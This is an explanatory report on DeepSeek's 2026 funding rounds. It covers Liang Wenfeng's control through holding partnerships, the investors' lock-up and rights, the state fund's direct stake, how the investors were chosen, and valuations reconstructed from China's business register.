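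Chinese law makes a general partner liable for all of a partnership's debts. Liang avoids most of that risk by making a company the general partner, because a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. A partnership that only holds shares should have few debts anyway.

Jack Ma controlled the Hangzhou payments company Ant Group in much the same way until 2023, through a company that was general partner of two partnerships with about half of Ant's shares.

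### What the investors gave up and what they got

The loss of votes made little difference to the investors in June, although it sounds like the harshest of the terms. DeepSeek is a limited liability company. Under China's Company Law, as revised in 2023, ordinary shareholder decisions in such a company need more than half of the votes. Changing the company's articles, issuing new shares, merging or dissolving takes two thirds. Shareholders with a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting or, if the company is deadlocked, ask a court to dissolve it.

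The outside investors in the first round together own 8.8% of DeepSeek. Even if they had all held shares directly, with full voting rights, they could not have blocked a decision or called a meeting without other shareholders' support.

The investors gave up more by not being shareholders. Any shareholder in a limited liability company, however small, can read its financial reports, ask to inspect its accounting books and sue its directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders can also buy their proportion of any new shares, unless they have all agreed otherwise. At DeepSeek, these rights belong to the partnership Hangzhou Chengli, and Liang decides whether it uses them.

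Limited partners do have some protection under a different statute, the Partnership Enterprise Law. They can see the partnership's own accounts, and can sue on its behalf if the general partner neglects its interests. But without a special clause in the partnership agreement, they can remove a general partner only for a serious failing, such as misconduct, and only if all the other partners agree. Hangzhou Chengli's agreement is not public, so its investors may have more or less power than this.

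In return, according to 机器之心, the investors got access to privileged financial information and priority in later rounds, both of which the outlet notes are common in venture capital. Here they also restore, by contract, two things that a direct shareholder would have had by law. The investors do seem to have received priority in the second round. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), in the *STAR Market Daily*, cites a person close to that round who said that first-round investors could get allocations before others. The same article reports that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek, so the access to information may have been more limited.

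The partnerships' votes will matter more as DeepSeek sells more shares. After the second round, outsiders from both rounds own about a quarter of the company, enough to call a meeting if they held their shares directly. The technology site IT之家, in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), put Liang's own remaining stake at an estimated 67.42%, barely above the two thirds he needs for the biggest decisions. One more sale of shares to outsiders could take his own holding below two thirds, but the partnerships' votes would keep his total above it.

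The lock-up is the heavier burden for a financial investor. Counted from the round's closing, it would last until June 2031. Start-ups do not usually impose such a rule. 机器之心 drew a comparison with ByteDance and OpenAI, whose shares investors actively trade although neither company was listed at the time. People close to Liang said the five years were meant to keep out anyone hoping for a quick exit. In 2023 he had complained that venture capitalists wanted quick exits.

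The lock-up is much harder for some investors to accept than for others. Tencent and CATL invest from their own balance sheets and can wait. But a venture fund formed in May 2026 with a seven-year life would have only about two years left to sell its stake after the lock-up ended.

### Better terms for the state fund

The National AI fund is the only outside investor that bought its shares directly from DeepSeek. The filings confirm that it holds the shares directly. It can vote them, and anonymous sources say the lock-up does not apply to it.

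The state fund doesn't seem to have paid extra for votes and the freedom to sell its stake. It invested about 980 million yuan, the more exact figure that 郑 gives, for 0.28% of DeepSeek, or 3.5 billion yuan per percentage point. The investors in Hangzhou Chengli paid about 30 billion yuan for 8.52%, which is also about 3.5 billion per point. Tencent paid this price without getting either right.

With 0.28% of the votes, the fund can't make or block decisions or call a special meeting, and it has no legal right to a board seat. It does have the rights of any direct shareholder, the most important of which is the right to ask to see DeepSeek's books. It can also challenge a shareholder decision that breaks the law or the company's articles. If Liang abused his control and seriously harmed the other shareholders, the fund could demand that DeepSeek buy back its stake at a reasonable price.

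The fund would lose some of these rights if DeepSeek became a joint-stock company, the legal form a Chinese company needs before it can list in Shanghai. A shareholder there normally needs 3% of the shares to inspect the accounting books and 1% to propose a resolution or sue on the company's behalf. The fund's stake would be below both thresholds, although a listed DeepSeek would have to publish far more about itself.

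A small stake can carry extra powers if the parties agree to them. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Press accounts of DeepSeek's terms mention voting rights for the National AI fund but no board seat or veto.

The Chinese state also doesn't need shares to influence a company like DeepSeek. Regulators halted Ant's stock-market listing in 2020 and made it restructure without needing to outvote Jack Ma, who gave up control in January 2023. The National AI fund's stake is probably more useful as a source of information and a sign of official approval than as a means of control.

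No source explains why the fund got an exception. The *STAR Market Daily* reported that one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not allow it to enter a structure of this kind. The National AI fund may have a similar rule, which would explain why it holds its shares directly and has the votes that come with direct ownership. Such a rule would not explain why the fund has no lock-up, since DeepSeek could have written one into a contract.

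Other state money entered by the same route as the other investors' money. A Zhejiang provincial fund holds about 6.9% of Monolith's vehicle, which 韦 converts to roughly 200 million yuan. In May, before the round closed, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek's first outside cheque came from the Chinese government, but most of the money came from elsewhere.

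### Choosing the investors

*DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026), which first appeared in the WeChat publication "elsewhere", gives the most detailed account of how DeepSeek picked its investors. Much of it is hearsay from people in venture capital, as Liu Jing often acknowledges, but other sources support two of its figures. In June it put the National AI fund's contribution at 980 million yuan, months before 郑 published a similar sum, and the minimum investment it reports matches the smallest stakes in the July filing.

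According to Liu Jing, there was reportedly a "whitelist" of well-funded, reputable funds. DeepSeek at first wanted at least 5 billion yuan from each investor, all of it in yuan, and did not allow investors to sell parts of their allocation to others. Very few Chinese venture funds can put even 3 billion into one company. After several of them asked to invest through more than one fund, DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion, the price of a 5% share of Hangzhou Chengli. Monolith started at 1.5 billion and ended at 3 billion, reportedly because the National AI fund took less than planned. If Monolith's entire increase came from that reduction, the National AI fund was originally due to invest about 2.5 billion.

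韦 writes that Liang chose most of the investors himself, though most had never met him in person. Their first contact with him was an online meeting in mid-May, where each institution got two places. He had largely settled the list by then.

A person with direct knowledge told The Information that Liang's team also asked to check the identity of every limited partner behind the investing funds, so that shares would not end up with unknown owners. Funds are usually limited partnerships, and some of their backers are funds too. Without such checks, the lock-up would be easy to evade, because a fund could keep its DeepSeek stake for five years, as agreed, while its backers sold their interests in the fund to anyone they liked.

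The round had ten listed investors. Liu Jing traced the ownership of the funds among them and counted roughly 100 institutions and individuals. Puquan's backers included state investors from the cities of Xiamen and Ordos, and Monolith's included the medicine maker Tongrentang and the distiller Yanghe. Insurance money made up a large part of IDG's contribution.

Some investors bought in indirectly, through chains of other entities. Zhong Shanshan, the billionaire founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, invested about 350 million yuan, by a media estimate, through an investment firm and two partnerships. Zhejiang Longsheng, a dye maker, acquired an indirect interest of about 0.086%, which would have cost about 300 million yuan at the round's price.

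DeepSeek preferred investors with no stake in other developers of large models, but it gave up that preference because leading Chinese technology funds without such a stake were hard to find. Monolith had backed Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, and according to Liu Jing, Loyal Valley had too.

DeepSeek was stricter about its staff. Liu Jing reports that Liang's most important demand, of companies and funds alike, was that they not hire DeepSeek's people or encourage them to start their own businesses. This fits his emphasis on keeping the team together. The demand was a real concession for Tencent, which builds its own models. But it could bind only investors, and ByteDance, which had reportedly hired Guo Daya, was not one of them.

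### Who kept foreign money out

Three well-known Chinese venture investors were missing from the final list or had left it early, and Liu Jing links two of the cases to foreign backers. One prominent investor, whom the article does not name, was expected to take part but reportedly dropped out after offering some of its allocation to Middle Eastern backers. Sequoia China, now called HongShan, never seemed likely to get in, and people close to the firm said its overseas backers were the concern.

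The third case is less clear. Hillhouse, one of Asia's largest investment firms, was supposed to invest 5 billion yuan. Then its founder, Zhang Lei, was supposed to invest personally instead, but in the end neither did. Liu Jing heard that the reasons were the timing of Hillhouse's own fundraising and worries about regulation.

American rules could have kept out some of this money. A US Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025 bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 calculations. If a model took more than 10^23, they may invest but must report it. A standard way to estimate the number of calculations is to multiply six by the number of parameters in use at a time and by the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10^24, which is under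 the limit for a ban. V4-Pro is much bigger and may exceed it. Liang was also raising money to train larger models, so an American fund would have been unwise to assume that DeepSeek would stay under the limit.

But a rule for Americans does not stop an investor from the Gulf. Nor would it explain why DeepSeek insisted on yuan from everybody.

Lazarus's article in May noted that the United States had barred its own investors from Chinese AI and chip companies, and that China was now restricting foreign investment in them too. No source reports that Beijing gave DeepSeek an order, though, and the conditions in Liu Jing's account are DeepSeek's own. Most likely, DeepSeek excluded foreign backers itself, knowing that the authorities would probably have objected to them. A possible Shanghai listing also gave it practical reasons to keep its ownership simple and Chinese.

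Despite the exclusion, foreigners own a small part of DeepSeek through companies that Liang was happy to accept. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, an investment group based in the Netherlands, and anyone with an American brokerage account can buy shares in JD.com or NetEase. The US rule generally exempts publicly traded shares. DeepSeek kept out foreigners who would have invested through a private fund, where only the fund manager knows who the investors are.

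### The case for one man's control, and the case against it

Liang probably wanted control because he plans to spend years on research that may not make money. A source told Jiang that leading the round himself would ensure he still steered the company. The outside investors in the June round could not have outvoted him anyway, but AI laboratories raise money repeatedly, and a founder who sells ordinary shares each time can gradually lose control even if no single round looks dangerous. By starting with the partnership, Liang avoided having to ask later investors for a privilege that earlier ones had not granted.

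Liang also has more at stake than anyone else, but his 20 billion yuan only partly aligns his interests with his investors'. The Low Down called it "perfect founder alignment", meaning that he loses money if they do. However, Liang could spend his whole fortune on reaching AGI and think it worthwhile even if DeepSeek never made a profit, while an insurance company that invested through IDG could not. His contribution is good evidence that he believes in the research, but weaker evidence that he shares his investors' wish for a return.

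Other AI companies have limited their investors' power without removing every check on the person in charge. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 13% of the shares but about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Shareholders who dislike his spending on AI cannot stop it, but they can read audited accounts every year and sell their shares on any trading day. DeepSeek's investors cannot sell until 2031, and a private contract determines what information they receive.

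Anthropic separated the two issues differently. In early 2025, Google owned 14% of the company but had no votes or board seat. Anthropic's founders do not have final control either, because a trust whose members own no shares can elect most of the directors. A trust like this can also protect research from impatient investors, but DeepSeek's structure goes further and protects Liang's control from everyone, including people who are not investors.

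This matters most where Liang's interests conflict. He controls High-Flyer as well as DeepSeek, and the two have shared chips. While he and people close to him owned both, it hardly mattered which company paid for a data centre. Now, if DeepSeek paid High-Flyer too much for computing, part of the loss would fall on Tencent, CATL and the hundred or so others behind them. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the investors would have trouble finding out, and the only outside shareholder with a direct right to ask for the books is a state fund with a 0.28% stake.

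The company also depends heavily on Liang's health and judgement. No succession plan is public, and whoever inherited his 99% of Hangzhou Chengce would also inherit the investors' votes. In July, during the second round, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was pausing the fundraising. Fan and Li reported that this was partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks had leaked.

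## July to November 2026: how the second round doubled in size

DeepSeek began its second round in mid-July, about a month after closing the first, and set out to raise 50 billion yuan. By the end of October it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion. Reports in between gave figures of 80 and 100 billion. All of these figures refer to the same round as it grew.

The Information reported the 50 billion target on 14 July. The Chinese business magazine *Caijing* repeated it in August, most fully in *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (2026). In October, Bloomberg and Reuters reported larger sums. TechNode relayed Bloomberg's report in *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026), and China Daily relayed Reuters' report in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

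| Date | Outlet | Amount (billion yuan) | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | The Information | 50 | Goal |
| Before 25 July | Bloomberg | At least 10 | Minimum goal |
| Early August | *Caijing* | 50 | Goal, after a pause |
| 27 August | *Caijing* | 50 | Goal, with the round reportedly near its end |
| 6 October | Bloomberg | At least 80, perhaps nearly 100 | Commitments, based partly on signed term sheets |
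| 13 October | Chinese press | About 100 | Raised goal |
| 22 October | Reuters | About 100 | Sum expected to close within days |
| 22 October | The Information | About 100 ($15 billion) | Closed sum |
| 30 October | The Information | 105.5 | Closed sum |

Bloomberg first reported the 80 billion as money that DeepSeek had almost secured, but later described it as an intermediate target. On 22 October, Reuters and The Information disagreed about whether the round had closed. Both may have been right, because the last signature and the last payment can be days apart in a deal with about thirty investors.

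Every figure in the table comes from unnamed people. In October, DeepSeek's press office declined to comment for the *STAR Market Daily*'s *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026). The business register recorded the new investors on 17 November, according to 钛媒体. Two days later, 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) still gave the total as a range of 100 to 105.5 billion.

### The pause in July

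A source said DeepSeek went back to investors so soon because it had turned many of them away in June (Jiang, 2026, *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*). An investor told *Caijing* that offers for the first round had exceeded 100 billion yuan, as reported in *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026). The round took in only about 31 billion yuan of outside money.

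Late in July, DeepSeek told some prospective investors orally that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days, as they had expected to. Fan and Li attributed the decision partly to Liang's anger over the leaked transcript. DeepSeek was then asking for a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan.

The talks resumed in early August after a short pause. Zhang's article gives the pause as about a month, but also dates the start of the round to mid-July and the suspension to later that month, so the pause can hardly have lasted more than two weeks. DeepSeek now wanted 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and planned to sign in the second half of August. Both sides hoped to keep the talks quiet this time, according to IT之家's *曝 DeepSeek 重启第二轮融资，拟募资 500 亿元* (2026), and some institutions had not yet heard that the round had resumed.

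On 27 August, several participants told *Caijing* that the round was nearly finished at 50 billion, but it continued for two more months and doubled in size.

### Why DeepSeek took more money at the same price

According to the October reports, the target doubled while the pre-money valuation stayed at about 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek sold more shares instead of raising its price, as a company with too many willing buyers usually would. At that valuation, 50 billion yuan buys about 9% of DeepSeek and 100 billion buys nearly 17%. To raise 100 billion for only 9%, Liang would have needed a pre-money valuation of a trillion yuan.

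Liang had grounds to ask for a higher price, though perhaps not a trillion. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue, which projects a year's sales from the current pace, at nearly 500 million dollars in July. In September it reported that he had told investors the figure was 1 billion dollars.

An investment banker not involved in the deal told the *STAR Market Daily* that the arrangement would let DeepSeek bring in investors who had missed the first round and build a larger cash reserve, so it wouldn't have to raise money again soon. Two sources cited the cost of chips to The Information. Over the four months of the round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. DeepSeek was also preparing for a possible AI bubble to burst.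 Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had already fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold when their lock-ups expired.

Fear of a bubble explains more of the doubling than chip prices do. Chip prices rose by about 27%, which would have raised a budget of 50 billion yuan to only about 63 billion. Fear of a bubble would also explain why the price for investors did not change. If Liang expected money to become scarce, he had good reason to accept what investors were offering rather than renegotiate the price and risk losing some of them.

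He also gave up less with the extra shares than most founders would have. As in June, the new investors' money went into a holding partnership that he controls, so he gave up more of DeepSeek's future profits but none of the votes.

The *STAR Market Daily* calculated that a round of 100 billion yuan would equal about a sixth of the money invested in China's private-equity and venture capital market in half a year.

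### Who invested, and how much

The register lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership for the second round, and the *STAR Market Daily* published the percentage each contributed. Their registered contributions total only 3.44 billion yuan, including 329 million from Tencent, so they show each partner's share but not the amount it paid. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%. The estimates below assume that the other partners paid at the same rate.

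| Type of investor | Estimated contributions (billion yuan) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Internet platforms | Tencent 10, Meituan 3, NetEase 2.5, Ctrip 1.5, Xiaohongshu 1 | 18 |
| Battery maker | CATL 10 | 10 |
| Telecom operators | China Mobile 8, China Telecom 3 | 11 |
| Securities firms and insurer | CITIC Securities 8, China Life 5, CICC 2 | 15 |
| Chip companies and their funds | Shixi Capital 3.5, a fund linked to SMIC 1.7, GigaDevice 1.5 | 6.7 |
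| Makers of phones, cars, appliances and electronics | vivo 3, Midea 3, Luxshare 2.9, Geely 1 | 9.9 |
| Private funds | Monolith 7.5; Boyu, CPE, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang about 3.5 each; Gaorong and Legend 3 each; Hengdian and Hongzhuo 1.5 each | 34 |

Nearly all of these estimates come out at a round half billion, which suggests the rate is right. They also match the sums The Information had reported for Monolith and Boyu before the filing appeared. At this rate, the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan. The National AI fund reportedly invested another 1 billion outside it, which brings the total to the 105.5 billion reported in the press.

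The list also shows that CATL invested through three funds and the investment bank CICC through two, which is why the register has 31 investors when The Information counted "nearly 30". The Information's figure for CATL includes money from its chairman, Zeng Yuqun.

By the estimates above, investors from the first round supplied about 41 billion yuan, or 39% of the money, less than the roughly half forecast in the October reports. JD.com, which put 3 billion yuan into the first round, is not among the 31 partners, and no source gives a reason.

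The chip companies are harder to identify. The Information named the memory-chip maker CXMT, its chairman Zhu Yiming and SMIC as investors, but neither CXMT nor SMIC appears in the register under its own name. The register does list a fund associated with SMIC's investment affiliate. It also lists GigaDevice, a chip designer that Zhu founded, and a fund run by Shixi Capital, which GigaDevice helped set up. In August *Caijing* expected about 5 billion yuan to come through Shixi, including 1.5 billion for GigaDevice. In the end, 3.5 billion came from Shixi and 1.5 billion directly from GigaDevice, for the same total. Two people close to Shixi told the magazine that Zhu was overseeing the investment himself, so "CXMT" may be shorthand for his group of companies.

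### What the investors could want from DeepSeek

Several participants told *Caijing* that Liang looked for companies that could help DeepSeek. In the second round he preferred industrial investors to purely financial ones, especially large companies that supply AI developers or could use their models. One manager of a state fund who asked to join had to write a paragraph explaining how the fund could help.

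Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026), in Yicai, describes what the different industries could offer. Internet platforms have social networks, content and shops where people might use a model. Telecom operators sell cloud services and have many business customers. Phone and appliance makers control the devices people use to reach an AI assistant, and chip companies are part of the supply chain for computing power.

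Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a phone maker such as vivo could put a DeepSeek assistant on its handsets, and China Mobile could sell access to the models along with its cloud services, without owning part of DeepSeek. A shareholder might hope for more, such as early access to new models or help from DeepSeek's engineers in adapting them. No source reports that any investor has obtained such a promise.

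Reporters have found only a few actual business ties:

- Some of the internet platforms in the round will work with DeepSeek, a person familiar with the matter told the *STAR Market Daily*, without naming them.
- CITIC Securities, which invested about 8 billion yuan, is also preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing. 郑 cites a newspaper that confirmed this with an informed source.
- High-Flyer and a sister firm bought about 175 million yuan of CXMT shares when the chipmaker listed in Shanghai in July.

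CITIC has the clearest of these ties, because it could earn fees from the listing as well as a profit on its shares. The CXMT purchase is weaker evidence of a partnership, because High-Flyer spread it across 194 of its investment products and Chinese quant funds routinely apply for shares in new listings. *Caijing* nevertheless presents it as part of a move towards industrial cooperation, along with DeepSeek's own purchase of 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree in August. DeepSeek agreed to hold those shares for three years.

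CATL's reasons are less obvious. The battery maker doubled its contribution from 5 to 10 billion yuan, matching Tencent's. Data centres use batteries for backup power, but no source reports that DeepSeek has ordered any. CATL may just think DeepSeek's shares are a good investment.

That is the whole purpose for most of the private funds and the insurer. Liang preferred industrial investors, but private funds were the largest group and provided about a third of the money. Some of that money came from industrial companies, so the distinction between the two groups is blurred.

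### The state-backed share

State-backed investors supplied about 2% of the first round and 27% of the second, according to The Information. The 2% was the National AI fund's investment of about 1 billion yuan. The fund invested the same amount in the second round, so the increase came from other state-backed investors.

By the estimates above, China Mobile and CITIC Securities each invested about 8 billion yuan, China Life 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion and CICC 2 billion. With the National AI fund's 1 billion, these state investors put in 27 billion, or a little under 26% of the round. Counting the fund linked to SMIC, which The Information describes as state-owned, brings the share to 27%.

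The kind of investor DeepSeek wanted explains part of the increase. The state controls all three of China's main telecom operators, so raising money from the telecom industry meant taking state money. The larger target also brought in state money, because few investors can put 5 billion yuan or more into one private company. Six did in this round, and three of them, China Mobile, CITIC Securities and China Life, are state-backed.

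Policy may also have played a part. The *STAR Market Daily* reports that many contributors invested partly to support Chinese AI models. No source says the government told anyone to invest or told DeepSeek to accept the money.

The 27% figure is based on who owns the investors and doesn't measure control over DeepSeek. State-backed investors in the second round bought a little under 5% of the company. Most of their money went through Hangzhou Chengyan, where Liang casts the votes, so China Mobile, like Xiaohongshu, has no vote at shareholders' meetings. Among the state-backed investors, only the National AI fund can vote, and it holds well under 1% of the shares.

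These bodies also have their own interests and do not necessarily act together. China Daily reported in May that China Mobile had joined state funds from Beijing and Shanghai in backing Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's main rivals. It interpreted this as the "national team" gathering around a small group of Chinese AI companies. An investor with stakes in two competitors has less reason to favor either. China Mobile could still influence DeepSeek as a large customer or partner.

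The comparison between the two rounds is also rough, because both percentages leave out state money invested through private funds, such as the provincial and city money behind Monolith and Puquan in June. State money therefore made up more than 2% of the first round. It probably made up more than 27% of the second, but nobody has published a full count.

### How DeepSeek rationed the places

Even after the round doubled in size, some investors who wanted to join could not. Several investors from the first round used their priority to invest much more. Monolith increased its investment from 3 billion yuan to 7.5 billion, while Loyal Valley and Shixiang each increased theirs from about 1.5 billion to 3.5 billion.

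DeepSeek also checked the investors behind the funds. Several fund managers wanted money from one limited partner, but it could not take part because DeepSeek did not approve it. The *STAR Market Daily* reported that another would-be investor tried to take part through a special-purpose vehicle, a company or partnership set up to make a single investment. DeepSeek's side examined where the money came from, and the investor never learned the criteria or why the application had failed. The investor had seen almost nothing like it in other private investments.

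Investors who got in had little power over the terms. Some asked their fund managers to push for better ones, and the managers nearly always replied that there was no room to negotiate. Investors also had little information about DeepSeek to judge the price by, so many must have relied on the company's reputation and on who else was investing.

DeepSeek may have made an exception for the lock-up. A participant told *Caijing* in August that it might fall from five years to three, and that first-round investors were discussing changes to their own agreements. The reason was DeepSeek's plan to list its shares, so a shorter lock-up would also have suited the company.

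Some industrial companies had to invest through a fund even after DeepSeek was willing to accept them. Monolith's fund for the round had money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the bubble-tea chain Mixue, the mining company Zijin and the AI chip designer MetaX. Mixue owns part of Monolith's fund, which owns part of Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns part of DeepSeek. This gave DeepSeek one investor instead of 13, but it put another manager between Mixue's money and DeepSeek.

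Demand for places in the round led the funds to raise money themselves. CATL, Monolith, Shixi Capital and Shixiang raised or enlarged funds in September and October, although the *STAR Market Daily* could not fully confirm how much of that money was for DeepSeek. In mid-October people were still asking about places in any fund that had not closed.

Others stayed out by choice or because of their own rules. One state investor could not accept the partnership structure. In August, *Caijing* listed an investment platform owned by the city of Hefei as a possible investor, but it is not among the 31 partners. It may have dropped out or invested through one of the funds.

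Some investors chose to wait because they thought the likely return was too low after taxes and other costs, according to the *STAR Market Daily*. Suppose an investor puts 100 yuan into a fund that charges 2 yuan a year for five years and takes 20% of any profit, which are common terms. The fund has 90 yuan left to invest. If DeepSeek's shares rise by 50% over the five years, the 90 yuan becomes 135. The fund takes 7 yuan of the 35 yuan profit, and the investor gets back 128, a return of about 5% a year before tax.

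## What company filings show about price and ownership

China's business register gives the size of each stake in DeepSeek, so one known payment is enough to work out the price for everyone who bought at the same time. The 2026 filings, combined with payment amounts that unnamed sources gave reporters, imply that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan after the first round and 605.5 billion after the second. The press figure for the second round, 615.5 billion, is 10 billion too high to match the filings and payments. Liang still owns about two thirds of DeepSeek, and he appears to control more than 99% of the votes.

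### What the register records and leaves out

DeepSeek's registered capital rose three times in 2026, after more than two years without a change.

| Date | Registered capital (yuan) | Who took the new capital (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10,000,000 | Starting point: Ningbo Cheng'en 9,900,000, Liang 100,000 |
| April 2026 | 15,000,000 | Liang 5,000,000 |
| July 2026 | 16,447,496 | Hangzhou Chengli about 1,401,600, National AI fund about 45,900 |
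| November 2026 | 19,918,707 | Hangzhou Chengyan 3,438,974, National AI fund 32,237 |

Liang and his High-Flyer colleagues have owned most of DeepSeek through the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en since 2023. DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026) reports the April increase, citing the data service Tianyancha. The November amounts come from Qichacha, as reported in *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026) by the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻. The July split is calculated from the November percentages.

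Most of what an investor pays goes into an account called the capital reserve, which the public register does not show. Tencent's registered contribution of 329 million yuan to Hangzhou Chengyan corresponds to 329,000 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital.

The partnership's figures are nominal too, which is why the digits match. Hangzhou Chengyan's registered contributions total 3,438,979,000 yuan, of which 5,000 yuan belongs to its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. The investors' remaining 3,438,974,000 yuan is exactly 1,000 times the partnership's 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek capital. Whoever drew up the papers seems to have picked a multiple that kept everyone's share in proportion. If 3.44 billion yuan had been the real price of the partnership's 17.265% stake, all of DeepSeek would have been worth 19.9 billion yuan, less than Liang alone reportedly committed in June.

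The register also leaves out the contracts, so it contains nothing about the lock-up or the investors' access to information. It records subscribed capital, which an owner has promised to pay in, so an entry does not prove that the money has arrived.

### The price in June

If the outside investors' 8.80% of DeepSeek cost about 31 billion yuan, the company was worth about 352 billion yuan, including the new money. The National AI fund bought 0.2793% of the company, and the price of 980 million yuan reported by 郑 implies a similar value of 351 billion.

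Published valuations for June differ by more than 70 billion yuan. Read's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) gives "above CNY 330 billion" in the headline and more than 50 billion dollars in the text. At the exchange rate of the time, 50 billion dollars was about 338 billion yuan, so the two figures are probably the same estimate. Liu Xiaojie also puts the post-money valuation at around 330 billion yuan.

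Other outlets gave higher valuations. Reuters reported a range of 350 to 400 billion yuan shortly before the round closed, and Jiang's June figure of 59.2 billion dollars matches the top of that range. The Chinese technology outlet Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) gave a pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion yuan, or about 400 billion with the outside investors' money included.

Since the filings fix the outsiders' stake at 8.80%, each valuation implies a different total payment:

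| Post-money valuation (billion yuan) | Cost of 8.80% (billion yuan) | Cost of the National AI fund's stake (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 29.0 | 0.92 |
| 350 | 30.8 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 35.2 | 1.12 |
| Reported payments | About 31 | 0.98 |

The 400 billion yuan figure looks wrong because it would mean outside investors paid 4 billion yuan more than anyone reported. A valuation of exactly 330 billion yuan is closer but still off. "More than 50 billion dollars" is correct but vague, since 351 billion yuan was about 52 billion dollars. Reuters' lower figure was the best of the published estimates.

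### Where Liang's 20 billion yuan might be

The July filing shows no new shares issued to Liang for his reported 20 billion yuan, and the November filing makes it unlikely that he was due to receive them later. His 25.6041% stake in the enlarged company equals 5.1 million yuan of registered capital, the same amount he held in April. Ningbo Cheng'en's holding hasn't changed since 2023 either.

So if the money was for shares, it was probably for the ones he received in April, when, according to the South Korean technology site Digital Today, his registered capital rose by 5 million yuan. At 20 billion yuan, those shares would have cost 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, less than a fifth of the roughly 21,400 yuan that outsiders paid in June.

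At the low price of 4,000 yuan per yuan of registered capital, all 15 million yuan of capital would have been worth 60 billion yuan, or about 9 billion dollars. That is close to the valuation of at least 10 billion dollars given in The Information's first report, on 17 April. Liang could therefore have bought his shares at roughly the valuation under discussion at the time, before investors' interest drove it up. No source reports that he did, and he may equally have paid only the nominal 5 million yuan in April.

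Alternatively, he could have put the 20 billion into the capital reserve without taking any shares for it. He would have lost little by this, because he already owned nearly 90% of the company and would have kept most of the benefit.

The June price suggests that the investors did count Liang's money. At that price, the 15 million yuan of capital that existed before they invested was worth about 320 billion yuan. If the parties had agreed that DeepSeek was worth 300 billion yuan before anyone put money in, Liang's 20 billion would raise that to 320 billion, and the outsiders' 31 billion would bring the total to 351 billion. On these terms the National AI fund's stake would have cost 980 million yuan, the amount that 郑 reports.

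Round numbers can match by chance, so this is suggestive at best. But it would explain why the press described a round of 51 billion yuan when the filings show new shares for only 31 billion. The outsiders would have paid a price that included Liang's contribution, whether he made it in April or June or only promised it.

### The price in the second round

The second valuation takes three steps:

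1. Tencent supplied 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan's contributions, and the partnership owns 17.2650% of DeepSeek.
2. Multiplying the two percentages gives Tencent's indirect stake from this round, 1.6514% of DeepSeek.
3. If 1.6514% cost 10 billion yuan, 100% was worth about 605.5 billion.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, in the *STAR Market Daily*, put Monolith's investment at about 7.5 billion yuan. Monolith's share of the partnership was 7.1740%. Together, these figures also give 605.5 billion yuan.

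A third check uses the round's reported totals instead of any single investor's payment. Before the November filing, reporters had put the pre-money valuation at about 500 billion yuan and the money raised at 105.5 billion. If both figures were right, the post-money valuation was 605.5 billion yuan, and the investors should have received 17.42% of the company. The filing shows that they received 17.43%, with 17.27% going to the partnership and 0.16% in new shares to the National AI fund.

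The press usually gives the figure as 615.5 billion. It appears in 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's 30 October report, and Yicai Global and others repeated it. IT之家 attributes it to the *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper that cited a person familiar with the deal. None of these articles gives 605.5 billion, which comes only from multiplying out the percentages.

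A post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan can be right only if other reported figures are wrong. At that valuation, the investors would have had to pay 107.3 billion yuan for their 17.43%, or receive a smaller stake for 105.5 billion. The pre-money valuation would also have been 510 billion instead of 500 billion. An investor might have agreed to 510 billion, but the payments would still not match the filed stakes.

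A one-digit error seems the most likely explanation. Chinese newspapers count large sums in units of 100 million yuan, so the two valuations appear as 6055 and 6155. Both figures could also be correct, because the higher one may include shares that DeepSeek had promised to staff but not yet issued, worth about 10 billion yuan at the round's price. The gap is under 2%, too small to matter to an investor, but it suggests that most outlets copied the number without checking it.

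### How much the price rose

DeepSeek's total value rose by about 73% between the two rounds, from 351 billion to 605.5 billion yuan. This overstates the first investors' gain, because 105.5 billion yuan of the increase was money raised in the second round.

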